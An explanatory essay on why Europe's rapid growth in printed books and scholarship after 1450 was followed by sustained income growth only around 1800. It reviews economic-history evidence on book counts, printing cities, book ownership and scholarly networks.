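# The lag between the growth of knowledge in Europe after 1450 and the growth takeoff around 1800

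## What the lag is and what could explain it

European knowledge began to grow rapidly around 1450, when Johannes Gutenberg and his partners set up the first press with movable type in Mainz. Over the next three centuries, Europeans printed more and more books, founded scientific societies and learned to read in growing numbers. Output per person, the usual measure of average income, rose little for most of that time. It began to climb decade after decade only around 1800, first in Britain, a change that economists call the growth takeoff. The lag is the roughly 350 years between the start of rapid growth in knowledge and the takeoff.

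Economic historians find the lag puzzling because they would expect printing, science and schooling to make an economy more productive. Jeremiah Dittmar, an economist who studied the spread of the press, compares it to the delay with computers, which had no visible effect on national productivity figures until the mid-1990s. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a Nobel Prize background paper on that year's economics prize, suggests that artificial intelligence could speed up the accumulation of useful knowledge. How soon that would raise incomes may depend on what caused the earlier lag.

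### The dates

Growth was much slower before the takeoff than after it. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, contrasts growth in output per person of 0.2 percent a year with growth of 1.5 percent. Income takes about 350 years to double at the lower rate, which is as long as the lag, and about 47 years at the higher rate. According to the Nobel Prize paper, Sweden and Britain had almost no long-run growth from 1300 to 1700, though that period included both the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Both countries have averaged around 1.5 percent a year over the past two centuries.

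Both ends of the interval are open to dispute. Book production was already growing before the printing press appeared around 1450. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimate that it grew by about one percent a year, on average, in Western Europe from the sixth century through the eighteenth. A historian interested mainly in knowledge relevant to production might start the interval in the 1660s, when new scientific societies were established in London and Paris. The founders of London's Royal Society took their aims from Francis Bacon, who wanted teams of specialists to collect facts, run experiments and apply the results.

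The lag's end date depends on what is measured. Output per person accelerated around 1800. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson 2021) estimates that productivity, or how much an economy gets out of its workers, land and capital, began to rise in England around 1600. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai 2025) dates the start of sustained productivity growth in Britain to the 1640s.

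| Start | End | Length of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Printing, about 1450 | Faster growth of output per person, about 1800 | about 350 years |
| Printing, about 1450 | First growth of English productivity, about 1600 | about 150 years |
| Scientific societies, 1660s | Faster growth of output per person, about 1800 | about 140 years |
| Scientific societies, 1660s | First growth of English productivity, about 1600 | none: productivity moved about 60 years earlier |

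The bottom row matters for any argument about science because, if productivity was already rising in 1600, the Royal Society cannot have started the rise, although it may have helped to sustain it. The top two rows share a starting point but differ by two centuries because one uses output per person and the other uses productivity.

### The main terms

Output per person is everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population. If a village of 100 people harvests 200 tonnes of grain and makes nothing else, its output per person is two tonnes.

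Total factor productivity, or "productivity" for short, is output relative to the combined quantity of labour, capital and land that went into making it. Bouscasse and colleagues begin with a simple version that leaves out capital:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, Z is land, L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much land matters to production. Dividing both sides by L gives output per person, on the assumption that everyone works:

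Y/L = A × (Z/L)^α

Suppose α is one half and the village doubles to 200 people on the same fields. With unchanged methods, the harvest rises only to about 283 tonnes, and output per person falls from 2 tonnes to 1.4. The villagers would have to raise A by 41 percent to get back to 2 tonnes each. They could therefore improve their farming a great deal over a century without eating any better, so productivity can start to grow long before output per person does.

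This is the normal result in a Malthusian economy. Mokyr and Voth, in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, reduce the model to two assumptions. Population grows faster when incomes are higher, because births rise and deaths fall, and income per person falls as population grows, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. A better plough then raises wages for a time, but the population grows until wages fall back to the level at which births and deaths balance, so the only lasting result is more people. The Black Death had the opposite effect. It killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, wages surged, and English living standards reached a level they did not regain until the nineteenth.

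Human capital means the skills and education that make people more productive. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics textbook, taught such skills to young men who hoped to become merchants. Economic historians often approximate human capital by years of schooling. Using that measure for Britain, Broadberry and Zhai calculate that education per head rose by 0.78 percent a year between the 1450s and the 1640s, enough to more than quadruple it, while output per person fell by 0.03 percent a year. With the weight they give to human capital, the extra schooling should have added about 0.16 percentage points a year to growth. Longer working years should have added another 0.10, and shrinking land per head took away about 0.09. Since output per person did not rise, the sum balances only if productivity fell by 0.19 percent a year. Productivity is not observed directly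 but calculated as the growth left over after subtracting the other contributions, so an error in the schooling figures, or in the value placed on a year of school, would also distort the productivity estimate.

The last pair of terms comes from Mokyr, who divides useful knowledge, which people can apply in production, into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, uses the steam engine to illustrate how the two interact. Evangelista Torricelli discovered in 1643 that air exerts pressure, which is propositional knowledge. Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump and Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707 used that fact, and their designs are prescriptive knowledge. People can also gain prescriptive knowledge without propositional knowledge. According to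 Econlib's biography of Mokyr, James Hargreaves arrived at the spinning jenny by tinkering, without relying on a scientific principle. But not knowing why a method works can be a drawback. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, saw that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel Prize paper suggests that people might have taken his idea seriously sooner if there had been proof that bacteria existed.

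### Possible explanations

Historians and economists have proposed at least seven ways to account for the lag, and several could be true together.

- The knowledge series count the wrong things. Sermons and law books enter a count of printed titles alongside manuals on mining. If knowledge relevant to production took off only in the seventeenth century, two of the three and a half centuries disappear.
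- The output series miss gains. For several European countries, historians reconstruct early output from wages, food prices and the size of towns. A new or better good, such as a book that a shopkeeper could afford, may leave no trace in such figures.
- Gains went into population. Better techniques fed more people at the same standard of living.
- Knowledge compounded slowly, or had to pass a threshold. Steady growth from a very small base is invisible for generations. A new method may also improve for a long time before it becomes cheaper than the old one, or may pay only once many other industries have modernised too.
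- Findings were hard to turn into techniques. Part of the difficulty was access cost, the cost to one person of finding, obtaining and understanding what another already knows. Printing itself is an example: Gutenberg's circle kept the metal alloys and the casting of type as trade secrets, and the first known printed manual on making type dates from 1540, some ninety years after the first press.
- A complement was missing. Knowledge may need something beside it, such as skilled mechanics, capital or secure markets. Leonardo da Vinci could draw a helicopter, but nobody around him could have built one.
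- Knowledge did not cause the takeoff. Ó Gráda (2016), in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?*, describes a dispute that is still open: scholars of textiles credit talented artisans without scientific training, while scholars of steam power regard the links with science as fundamental. Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, sets Mokyr's "idealist" account, which turns on the ideology of the Enlightenment, against a run of recent "materialist" ones, and counts the cause of the Industrial Revolution among the unsolved puzzles.

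These explanations have different implications for the lag. If the data series are wrong, there may have been little or no lag. If knowledge was compounding, Europe in 1600 was already on course for the takeoff and needed only time. If a complement to knowledge was missing, more time would not have produced a takeoff, even if knowledge had kept accumulating.

Population growth can account for only part of the lag. It may have offset the productivity gains of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but there seem to have been no gains to offset in the first 150 years after Gutenberg. Bouscasse and colleagues correct their productivity estimates for changes in population and still find no growth before 1600. Broadberry and Zhai, who use different data and a different method, also find no productivity growth in Britain between the 1450s and the 1640s. Something else has to explain this early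 period, whether knowledge was slow to be turned into practical use, something needed to make it productive was missing, or the estimates are wrong.

### Sufficient, necessary, and fast

Mokyr observes in a 2005 article that printing by itself was not decisive, or else the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. This argument from the lag is sound, but it shows only that knowledge was either insufficient for growth or slow to produce it. If knowledge had been both sufficient and fast-acting, growth would have followed soon after 1450, and it did not. Someone who believes that knowledge alone was enough can still accept every date in the table above and reply that knowledge takes centuries to produce growth.

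Comparing countries gives further reason to doubt that reply. According to Broadberry and Zhai, output per person showed no upward trend between 1300 and 1800 anywhere in their European data outside Britain and the Netherlands. The countries without growth include Italy, France and Germany. Germany had the press first, and German master printers carried it to most of the other cities that adopted it before 1500, yet output per person in Germany showed no upward trend in the three and a half centuries after printing began. This is not conclusive, because Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century, and someone who thinks knowledge acts slowly could count that as a late success. But by then Germans could also copy British machines, so their takeoff is weak evidence that home-grown knowledge would have been enough.

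The lag is evidence that growing knowledge was not enough by itself to produce a takeoff, but it is not evidence about whether knowledge was necessary. Knowledge was necessary if no takeoff would have happened without it. Europe had growing knowledge throughout the years from 1450 to 1800, so those years cannot show what would have happened without that knowledge. Testing this would require cases in which the knowledge was absent.

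One way to test whether knowledge contributed to growth is to compare places that had more of it with places that had less. Dittmar compares European cities that acquired a press between 1450 and 1500, about 200 out of more than 1,000, with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at the same pace beforehand. From 1500 to 1600, the populations of the printing cities grew by 21 to 60 percentage points more, depending on the method, in a century when the average city grew by 30 percent. The highest estimate comes from a check on whether printers had simply picked promising towns. Early printers spread out from Mainz, so a city's distance from Mainz helps to predict whether it got a press, but it does not predict how fast the city had been growing before. This is good evidence that printing helped the cities that had it, but it does not show that printing was necessary, since cities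 without presses grew as well. Larger cities also do not necessarily mean a richer country, because some of the newcomers were migrants from other places.

Chinese ironmasters smelted with coke in the eleventh century, long before the British did, but no takeoff followed. From the seventeenth century the number of noted scientists grew faster in Britain than in China, and from the 1690s productivity rose in Britain while it declined in China. This is what one would expect if science were necessary for a takeoff. But Broadberry and Zhai also describe a China that was short of farmland, with grain markets becoming less integrated and a labour force that stayed in agriculture. Comparing only two countries cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

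Mokyr concedes that many of the early inventions of the Industrial Revolution owed little to science directly. In the 2005 article, he claims that without a growing stock of knowledge about why techniques worked, invention would have run into diminishing returns and petered out, and sustained growth after 1800 would not have followed. Earlier booms are a good way to test this claim. Dutch productivity grew fast between the 1540s and the 1620s because of better ships, drainage and finance, but the Dutch had lost their lead by 1800. That fits Mokyr's claim, though British and French trade barriers and a series of wars would have hurt the Dutch however much they knew.

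## Book production from 1450 to 1800

Economic historians usually measure the growth of European knowledge after 1450 by counting books, because libraries kept and catalogued them, while very little record remains of what millwrights told their apprentices. But book counts are useful for studying the lag only if books contained knowledge that could raise output, or at least tended to accompany it.

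### Titles and copies

Buringh and van Zanden, whose series runs from the sixth century to 1800, use books as a proxy for the accumulation of ideas. They count titles for the age of print, following rules set out by the statistics website Our World in Data. A title is a printed work that forms a separate whole, in one or more volumes. Gutenberg's Bible counts as one title and each new edition counts as another, but an unchanged reprint does not count. A work of 50 pages or more is a book, and anything shorter is a pamphlet.

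*Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (Baten and van Zanden, 2008) describes the catalogues used to count book production. One lists the output of Western European presses before 1501. Others cover the Netherlands, Belgium and works in English. France and Sweden have national libraries that keep a copy of every book published there, and the catalogues of the Leipzig and Frankfurt book fairs, which begin in 1565, help to trace international trade. Coverage is uneven, and works with no surviving copy cannot be catalogued. Buringh and van Zanden therefore adjust their counts for poorly covered regions and periods, but still regard the results as low estimates.

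Historians estimate how many copies were printed by multiplying the number of titles by the average print run, which for the early decades is largely guesswork. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* gives the example of Frederick Goff, who measured the popularity of a commentary on the epistles and gospels by assuming 400 copies for each of its more than 100 editions, or at least 40,000 copies in total. Other scholars have assumed an average run of 200, which would halve the total. By the seventeenth century, an average Dutch run was about 1,000 to 1,500 copies, according to Bibliopolis, a history of the book in the Netherlands. Buringh and van Zanden estimate that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century.

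Output per head is easier to track in titles than in copies. In an earlier version of their article, Baten and van Zanden put Western Europe's output at fewer than 10 titles a year per million inhabitants in the 1470s and 130 in the 1790s. That is at least a thirteenfold rise in 320 years, or about 0.8 percent a year. Copies must have risen faster, because print runs also grew. If the average run grew from 400 copies to 1,200, copies per head rose about fortyfold, or a little over 1.1 percent a year. Uncertainty about print runs could therefore triple the total increase, but it changes the annual rate by only about a third of a percentage point because the growth is spread over three centuries.

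Much of this rise may reflect cheaper books. Dutch book prices fell by almost 90 percent, relative to other prices, between 1460 and 1800. To infer literacy rates from book consumption, Buringh and van Zanden assume a price elasticity of demand of 1.4, meaning that a one percent fall in price raises purchases by about 1.4 percent. At that elasticity, a 90 percent fall in price would by itself multiply purchases about 25 times. Lower prices would then explain most of a fortyfold increase, without any change in people's schooling or curiosity. The rise is therefore good evidence that knowledge became easier to obtain, but weaker evidence that the amount of knowledge grew in proportion.

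In the fifteenth century Belgium and Italy produced the most book titles per head, but the Netherlands and Great Britain overtook them around 1600. Germany, where printing began, stayed in the middle. By the late eighteenth century the number of titles per head differed greatly between countries, especially between those in Europe and those in Asia.

| Country | Titles per million people per year, 1750–1800 |
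|---|---|
| Netherlands | 538 |
| Sweden | 219 |
| Great Britain | 198 |
| United States | 141 |
| Japan | almost 7 |
| China | about 3 |

The Dutch figure overstates how much the Dutch read because it includes titles produced for export. Ogilvie, Edwards and Küpker (2022), in *Economically relevant human capital or multi-purpose consumption good?*, cite an estimate that 35 percent of the titles produced in the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic were for the international market. If the share was similar a century later, about 350 titles per million people were for Dutch readers, still well above the Swedish figure.

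### Books and wages

If books spread useful knowledge, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) should have grown faster in countries that had more books. Baten and van Zanden test this in eight countries: Great Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden, Spain and Italy. They divide 1450 to 1850 into half-centuries, which gives them 54 observations, and check whether the number of titles per head in one half-century was related to the change in real wages between that half-century and the next. Using book figures from the earlier half-century makes it less likely that any relationship arose because rising wages let people buy more books.

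The regression also controls for initial wages, trade with other continents, changes in land per farm worker, outbreaks of plague and the Thirty Years' War. It includes a seven-point index of how well institutions protected merchants' capital from seizure. A separate constant for each country removes lasting differences between countries, such as those between Spain and Sweden.

With these controls, the coefficient on the logarithm of titles per head is 0.22. A country with one standard deviation more books than was usual at the time had wage growth about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The p-value is 0.063, so if books and wages were unrelated, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 6% of the time. Economists usually look for less than 5%. Literacy, which historians measure by whether people could sign their names, had no significant link with wage growth.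 In the earlier version of the article, Baten and van Zanden used somewhat different controls and found a coefficient of 0.32 and a p-value of 0.018. With only 54 observations, the result depends a good deal on the choice of controls.

Another problem is that richer people buy more books. Baten and van Zanden address this with instruments, variables that shift book production but should affect wages only through books. One is religious diversity, because rival churches printed works against each other. The other is the introduction of laws to spread schooling or literacy, such as Sweden's church law of 1686. With both instruments, the coefficient rises to 0.37 and the p-value falls to 0.036.

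Religious diversity is a questionable instrument, because it could affect wages in ways other than through book production. It brought civil wars, which hurt economies directly, and Baten and van Zanden allow for the Thirty Years' War in Germany but not for the Dutch Revolt or the English Civil War. Religiously diverse places may also have been more tolerant of foreign merchants and skilled refugees. The bias could be upward or downward, so the larger coefficient is not much more persuasive than the smaller one.

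Real wages fell in most of the eight countries as population grew, but stayed near their high fifteenth-century level in England, Belgium and the Netherlands. Even taken at face value, the result suggests only that books may have helped these three countries avoid a fall in wages as population grew, since no takeoff occurred in this period.

Baten and van Zanden therefore compare titles per head in 1750–1800 with the growth of output per person from 1820 to 1913, adding countries outside the original eight, including the United States, Russia, Japan, China and India. Countries with more titles per head grew faster. The link survives for growth between 1820 and 1870 when they control for how rich each country was in 1700, though only 15 countries have the data. The comparison is mostly between Western Europe and the United States on one side and Asia and Russia on the other, and these differed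 in many ways besides books. Books could have caused the growth, or they could be a sign of the schools, cities and secure merchants that caused it.

Sweden does not fit easily with the idea that books produce growth quickly. Before 1600 it had the fewest titles per head of the eight countries, and by the late eighteenth century it had slightly more than Britain. Yet it industrialised late and remained one of the poorer countries in the group for about two centuries after the law of 1686. The Dutch had 2.7 times as many titles per head as the British, but their wages around 1800 grew more slowly than the regression predicts. Baten and van Zanden could reply that a well-read country was well placed to catch up once industrialisation had begun. Book production would then predict which countries could follow Britain, but it would not explain why Britain industrialised first.

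### Cities with early presses

National averages obscure much of printing's effect because presses were in towns and books were expensive to transport. Merchants' records show that shipping and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) therefore compares cities. The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and people in cities with a press were best placed to benefit.

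Dittmar's lowest estimate of the extra growth of printing cities, 21 percent, comes from directly comparing similar cities. The highest, 0.58 in logarithmic units or about 78 percent, comes from using distance from Mainz to predict which cities got a press. The article's headline figure of 60 percent faster growth appears to be 0.58 rounded and not converted from logarithmic units.

Distance from Mainz isolates the effect of printing only if being near Mainz did not help a city in some other way. Dittmar finds that cities near Mainz were no more likely to have had a university in 1450 and were not significantly larger or smaller in 1500. He also repeats the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and finds no significant effect for any of them.

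These are good checks, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a more than threefold difference in population. The 21 percent figure is much more precise but more vulnerable to bias if printers picked promising towns.

The gains were also concentrated in ports. Among port cities, early adopters of the press grew far faster than the rest in the sixteenth century, although the sample has only 16 early-adopting ports. Among inland cities, the advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Printers had not favoured ports, which were less likely than other cities to get a press. Cheap books seem to have helped cities grow mainly where people could apply them to long-distance trade, which supports the view that knowledge needed a complement.

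Dittmar's explanation is that printing spread commercial skills. Printers issued hundreds of merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550. Some taught readers to convert currencies, divide profits and calculate interest, and others provided ready-made tables for these calculations. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Dittmar thinks that print did less to spread industrial techniques, which travelled mostly with skilled workers. In later work on sixteenth-century Germany, which Ogilvie and colleagues summarise, Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found that the publication of merchants' manuals was significantly related to city growth.

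### Why national figures show no effect

Economists have found no evidence in national figures that the printing press raised productivity or income. Dittmar could still be right about its effect on cities.

Printing cities grew partly through migration, which all city growth depended on because more people died in early modern towns than were born there. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for at least 18 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that printing cities did not grow at the expense of others.

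Cities were a small part of the economy. The 135 printing cities in Dittmar's comparison had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500, when most Europeans lived in the countryside. If one person in ten lived in a printing city, and the press raised output per person there by 20 percent over a century, national output per person would rise by about 2 percent, or 0.02 percent a year. Historians who reconstruct sixteenth-century output from wages and prices could not detect such a small change.

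Gregory Clark estimates that productivity in English book production rose twentyfold in the first 200 years of printing, according to Our World in Data. That is 1.5 percent a year, as fast as British output per person has grown since the takeoff. But printing was a tiny industry, and if it made up a thousandth of the economy, these gains would have added 0.0015 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. Dittmar reports that Clark calls the overall effect "unmeasurably small".

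Clark's calculation leaves out any productivity gains that came from reading books. If manuals had made farmers and weavers more productive, the gains would have appeared in farming and weaving, and they could have been large even if the printing trade was small. Most historians have these gains in mind when they call printing revolutionary. But any such gains were too small or too late to raise English productivity before 1600.

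### Which books mattered

Total title counts hide large differences in subject. Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, collected 5.5 million library records of books published in ten European countries between 1450 and 1800. About 12 percent of the records have a subject code. Religious works fell from up to 80 percent of the total in the first decade of printing to about 35 percent for much of the next two centuries, and to less than 10 percent by 1800. Science, medicine, technology and agriculture together rose from about 5 percent in the fifteenth century to about 12 percent in the late eighteenth. Books on technology and agriculture took off only after 1750.

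Multiplying those shares by the overall number of titles gives at most half a scientific or technical title per million people a year in the 1470s, and about 16 in the 1790s. This calculation is rough because the two data sets cover different countries. It suggests that scientific and technical books multiplied faster than books in general, but from such a low base that they remained scarce for generations. Printed works on technology became common only a few decades before the takeoff, so for them most of the lag disappears. This does not prove that they caused the takeoff, because growing industries would also have created demand for technical books.

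Queiró then tests whether a city's book production predicts its later population growth, comparing each city with itself at other times. Books on technology and on business and finance have the strongest relationship with growth, followed by books on medicine and history. Religion, literature and science as a whole have no robust relationship with growth, though chemistry and geology have one. If books were only a sign of wealth or general literacy, their subject should matter much less.

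Queiró's finding is hard to apply to the takeoff because the method works least well in the country and period that matter most for the lag. The relationship between books and growth holds in every period except the one beginning in 1750, when industrialisation was getting under way. It also cannot be detected in England. London printers had a legal near-monopoly there until the early eighteenth century and produced 93 percent of all titles, so where a book was printed is a poor guide to where English people read it.

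Queiró assumes that people put most new knowledge to use within about 25 years of publication. Assuming 12 or 50 years gives similar results, so the data don't help determine how long a useful book took to affect production.

### Book owners in Württemberg

Titles record what printers issued, so finding out what people owned requires other sources. Ogilvie and colleagues use inventories from the small town of Wildberg and the village of Auingen, both in the German territory of Württemberg. The law required officials to list a person's possessions at marriage and at death, including worthless, worn-out books. The inventories cover more than 5,000 people between 1610 and 1900, over half of them women.

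In eighteenth-century Württemberg, 87 percent of people marrying for the first time owned at least one book, though they owned only about two on average. A larger share of people could sign their names there than in England or the Low Countries. Württemberg's economy nevertheless stagnated, with strong guilds and little factory industry before the mid-nineteenth century. In 1913 its output per person was still only 88 percent of the German average.

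Book ownership does not fit the idea that books measured economic skills. Men and townspeople had more opportunities to profit from such skills than women and villagers. But from about 1680 women in the town owned more books than men of similar age and wealth, and by 1770 women in the village owned more than men in the town. Richer people owned only a few more books than poorer people, as if books were a necessity. Ownership also stagnated or fell in the half-century before industrialisation began.

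The explanation lies in the books' content and how people used them. In the town, 91 percent of the books were religious, and in the village, 96.4 percent were. Women carried hymn books to church as part of their Sunday dress. Families displayed books on a shelf in the living room, laid them on wounds to aid healing and put them in the beds of newborn babies. At the end of the eighteenth century, village women were still meeting to read aloud from a devotional work written in the 1630s.

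Wildberg and Auingen were small places in a slow-growing region, but the books people owned there were typical. Ogilvie and colleagues compare them with other towns and villages in Germany, Switzerland, France, England and the Netherlands, where religious works also averaged over 90 percent of the books people owned. The figure is about the same even among the wage earners and servants of eighteenth-century Paris. But the share of secular titles in the Frankfurt book fair catalogue rose from 71 percent in 1750 to 94 percent in 1800. A title count gives equal weight to a treatise that sold a few hundred copies and a hymn book found in every house, and it leaves out old books still in use. So publishers could issue mostly secular titles while most households owned little besides scripture and prayers.

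This evidence seriously weakens the claim that titles per head measure the skills of a whole population. It also shows that a society can have nearly universal book ownership for a century or more without growing. It does not overturn the link Baten and van Zanden find between books and wages, but it makes their explanation, advanced literacy among the general public, harder to accept.

The findings of Ogilvie and colleagues do little to weaken Dittmar's results for cities. A merchant's manual could make a difference to a port even if only a few hundred traders used it. Ogilvie and colleagues regard their findings as fully compatible with those of Dittmar and Seabold, and think books may well be a good measure of knowledge among the most skilled few.

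## Scientific and scholarly output before 1800

Book counts include sermons as well as chemistry texts, so historians who want to track science itself count scholars, library holdings of their works, notable discoveries and, from 1665, articles in scientific journals.

### Four ways of counting

Lists of scholars come from the records of universities and of academies, the learned societies that multiplied after 1650. They include obscure professors as well as famous ones. But some records have not survived, and people who worked with their hands seldom appear. Curtis and de la Croix (2026) point out in *Seeds of Knowledge* that the engineers of the Industrial Revolution generally did not belong to academies in the eighteenth century.

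Library catalogues show how much each scholar published, but they overstate the output of authors who stayed famous, because later editions and translations add to the total. Adam Smith wrote only two books, yet he ranks 62nd among the academics in Curtis and de la Croix's data. Authors who wrote in languages that many libraries collect probably score higher too.

Lists of notable discoveries depend even more on hindsight, since their compilers choose the results that later proved important. *Human Accomplishment and Growth in Britain since 1270* (Madsen, 2016) takes inventions from a chronology published in 1997 and scientists from a collection of 15,918 biographies published in 1984. Both sources are in English, and their compilers may have known British science better than Polish or Portuguese science.

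Journal articles are numerous and exactly dated, but the databases over-represent journals that publishers have since put online. A count that starts with the first journals in 1665 also leaves out what earlier scientists published in books.

### What academics worked on

Curtis and de la Croix used 535 sources to identify 60,145 people who taught at European universities or belonged to academies between 1000 and 1800. For 16,149 of them, the library catalogue WorldCat lists at least one subject, such as astronomy or Roman law. Each scholar has a score from 0 to 5 on each of 1,360 subjects, depending on how prominent the subject is in works by or about that person.

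Curtis and de la Croix then sort the scholars into fields with k-means clustering, a machine-learning method. It treats each scholar's 1,360 scores as the coordinates of a point and finds groups of points that lie close to their group's average. The researchers don't define the fields in advance. They use a statistical criterion to set the number of groups at ten, then name each group after its leading subjects. The names fit the historical records fairly well. Those records list 83 percent of the Law group as lawyers and 68 percent of the Science group as scientists.

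| Field | Published scholars | Median year of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | 7,317 | 1712 |
| Medicine | 1,651 | 1698 |
| Theology 1 (more Catholic) | 1,581 | 1615 |
| Culture | 1,086 | 1749 |
| Politics | 990 | 1756 |
| Theology 2 (more Protestant) | 940 | 1671 |
| Law | 727 | 1593 |
| Science | 661 | 1714 |
| Philosophy | 653 | 1700 |
| Botany | 543 | 1753 |

The classics category includes 45 percent of the scholars, partly because it also contains people who fit no other category. The science category covers mainly mathematics, astronomy and physics, and its most published scholars are Newton, Euler and Galileo.

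The more Catholic theology group declined from the late Middle Ages, and Classics overtook it around 1400. The more Protestant group grew during the Reformation but had shrunk again by 1700. Law was an early field; half of its published scholars were active before 1593. Politics gained in the eighteenth century, and Botany rose steadily.

The share of scholars working in science did not surge, even during the Scientific Revolution. Curtis and de la Croix suggest that universities had always taught some science, and that the revolution changed how scholars thought more than which fields they worked in. The number of scientists could still have grown rapidly, because the total number of scholars was rising. Headcounts also don't measure gains in knowledge, such as the ability to predict a comet's motion, which astronomers had in 1700 but not in 1500.

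### Scholars and regional income in 1900

Curtis and de la Croix test whether regions where more scholars were born before 1800 later became richer. They compare 172 European regions and weight each scholar roughly by the logarithm of the number of publications. Martin Luther, with 111,660 recorded publications, therefore counts about as much as a dozen minor authors. They use income in 1900 because earlier regional figures are too sparse.

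Additional scholarly output equivalent to 1,000 people with one publication each is associated with 20.56 percent higher income per person. This difference in output is very large, about two standard deviations. When regions are compared only with others in the same country, the same difference in output is associated with about 14 percent higher income.

The mix of fields is also related to later income. Within countries, regions with ten percentage points more of their scholarly output in Science and ten points less in Classics had about 13 percent higher income in 1900. The same shift from Classics to Botany goes with about 7 percent higher income. Ten points is a big shift, since only about 4 percent of published scholars were in Science. Regions with a larger share of Law had lower income, but this link is weaker within countries and may reflect differences between national legal systems.

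Prosperous regions may simply have produced more scholars. To address this, Curtis and de la Croix use the arrival of refugee scholars: Greeks who fled the Ottoman conquest, Catholics who left Britain and Protestants who left France. Most seem to have settled where they did because it was close. Regions that received them later produced more scholars of their own. With this approach, the estimated effect on income rises to about 36 percent.

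However, refugee scholars often arrived with other skilled refugees, who could have enriched a region on their own. Curtis and de la Croix reply that scholarly output can serve as a proxy for the skills of the whole educated elite. That is reasonable, but the result then no longer shows that scholarship itself raised incomes. There were too few refugee scholars in Science to test that field separately, so its link with income remains a correlation.

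Curtis and de la Croix also measure income around 1900, a century too late to explain the growth takeoff. By then Europe had chemical and electrical industries that drew directly on laboratory science, unlike the cotton mills of 1800. When they divide scholars into those born before and after 1600, the earlier group seems as closely tied to later income as the later one, although neither estimate is statistically significant. This gives little support to the view that the new science of the seventeenth century in particular raised incomes.

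### How universities and academies spread ideas

Knowledge might also have grown without reaching many people. De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello (2026) study its spread in *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio*, using a larger database of 88,792 scholars at about 200 universities and 150 academies. They link two scholars in any year when both belonged to the same institution and worked in similar fields. They assume that an idea starts with one person and that, each year, everyone who has encountered it has a fixed probability of passing it to each linked colleague.

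Nobody recorded such conversations, so the researchers have to infer the probability. They simulate the spread of two ideas: Leonhart Fuchs's botany, based on direct observation of plants, from 1542, and Regiomontanus's mathematical astronomy, from the 1450s. Then they look for the probability at which the simulation best predicts when cities founded botanic gardens and observatories. The best value is 0.45, but values from 0.3 to 1 fit almost as well, so the data are weak evidence of how readily colleagues shared ideas.

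The largest connected group in the network of scholars contained 35 percent of active scholars in 1600 and 90 percent by 1793. Academies created many of the links because they elected foreign members and a scholar could belong to several academies at once.

When de la Croix and colleagues remove academies from their simulation, Fuchs's botany dies out by 1700, and the median city's exposure to mathematical astronomy in 1793 falls by 95 percent. The 95 percent fall overstates the role of academies as bridges, because exposure depends on the number of informed scholars nearby, and removing academies also removes their members from the count. Keeping the academies' links but leaving their members out of the count already lowers exposure by 86 percent. Cutting the links as well removes about two-thirds of what is left, so the effect of bridging is still large.

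The researchers also imagine that someone other than Fuchs had introduced the new botany in 1542. In ten of eleven alternatives, from Oxford to Padua, nearly every relevant scholar had encountered the idea by 1793. The exception was Cracow. When Fuchs introduced it in Tübingen, the idea usually died out early because few of his colleagues there moved elsewhere, and the Thirty Years' War later disrupted the university.

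The simulations leave out books and private letters. Fuchs, for example, published his botany as a printed herbal, which people could buy without meeting him. The Danish-Norwegian writer Ludvig Holberg mocked a Swedish professor's theory that Sweden was Atlantis, but in the simulation he has no chance of having heard the theory until 1753, the year before his death. The results therefore cannot show that science would have stalled without academies.

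Removing the British Isles from the academic network reduces the median city's exposure to each idea by only about a quarter. If ideas could cross Europe without British scholars, Britain's place in the network is unlikely to explain why the takeoff began there.

### Growth in publications

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combine four databases to produce the longest-running estimates of publication growth. They find growth of 2.87 percent a year from 1675 to 1809, which doubles the total every 24.5 years, and 5.62 percent a year from 1815 to 1881, which doubles it every 12.6 years. An earlier study, Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, put growth in the first phase below 1 percent a year. It used the references cited in later papers, so it missed early work that later scientists had stopped citing.

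The newer rates measure growth in the accumulated total of publications, which rises quickly at first even if annual output stays the same. If journals had published a constant number of articles every year from 1665, the total would still have grown by about 1.9 percent a year between 1675 and 1809. Annual output needed to rise by only about 1.5 percent a year for the total to grow at the 2.87 percent that Bornmann and colleagues report. That is still faster than European book production, which had grown by about one percent a year since the sixth century, and it implies roughly eight times as many publications a year in 1800 as in 1665.

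The same arithmetic applies to Britain, where the cumulative total of articles grew by 7.73 percent a year between 1780 and 1805. The British count starts only in the 1780s, so a constant number of articles a year could produce roughly that growth rate.

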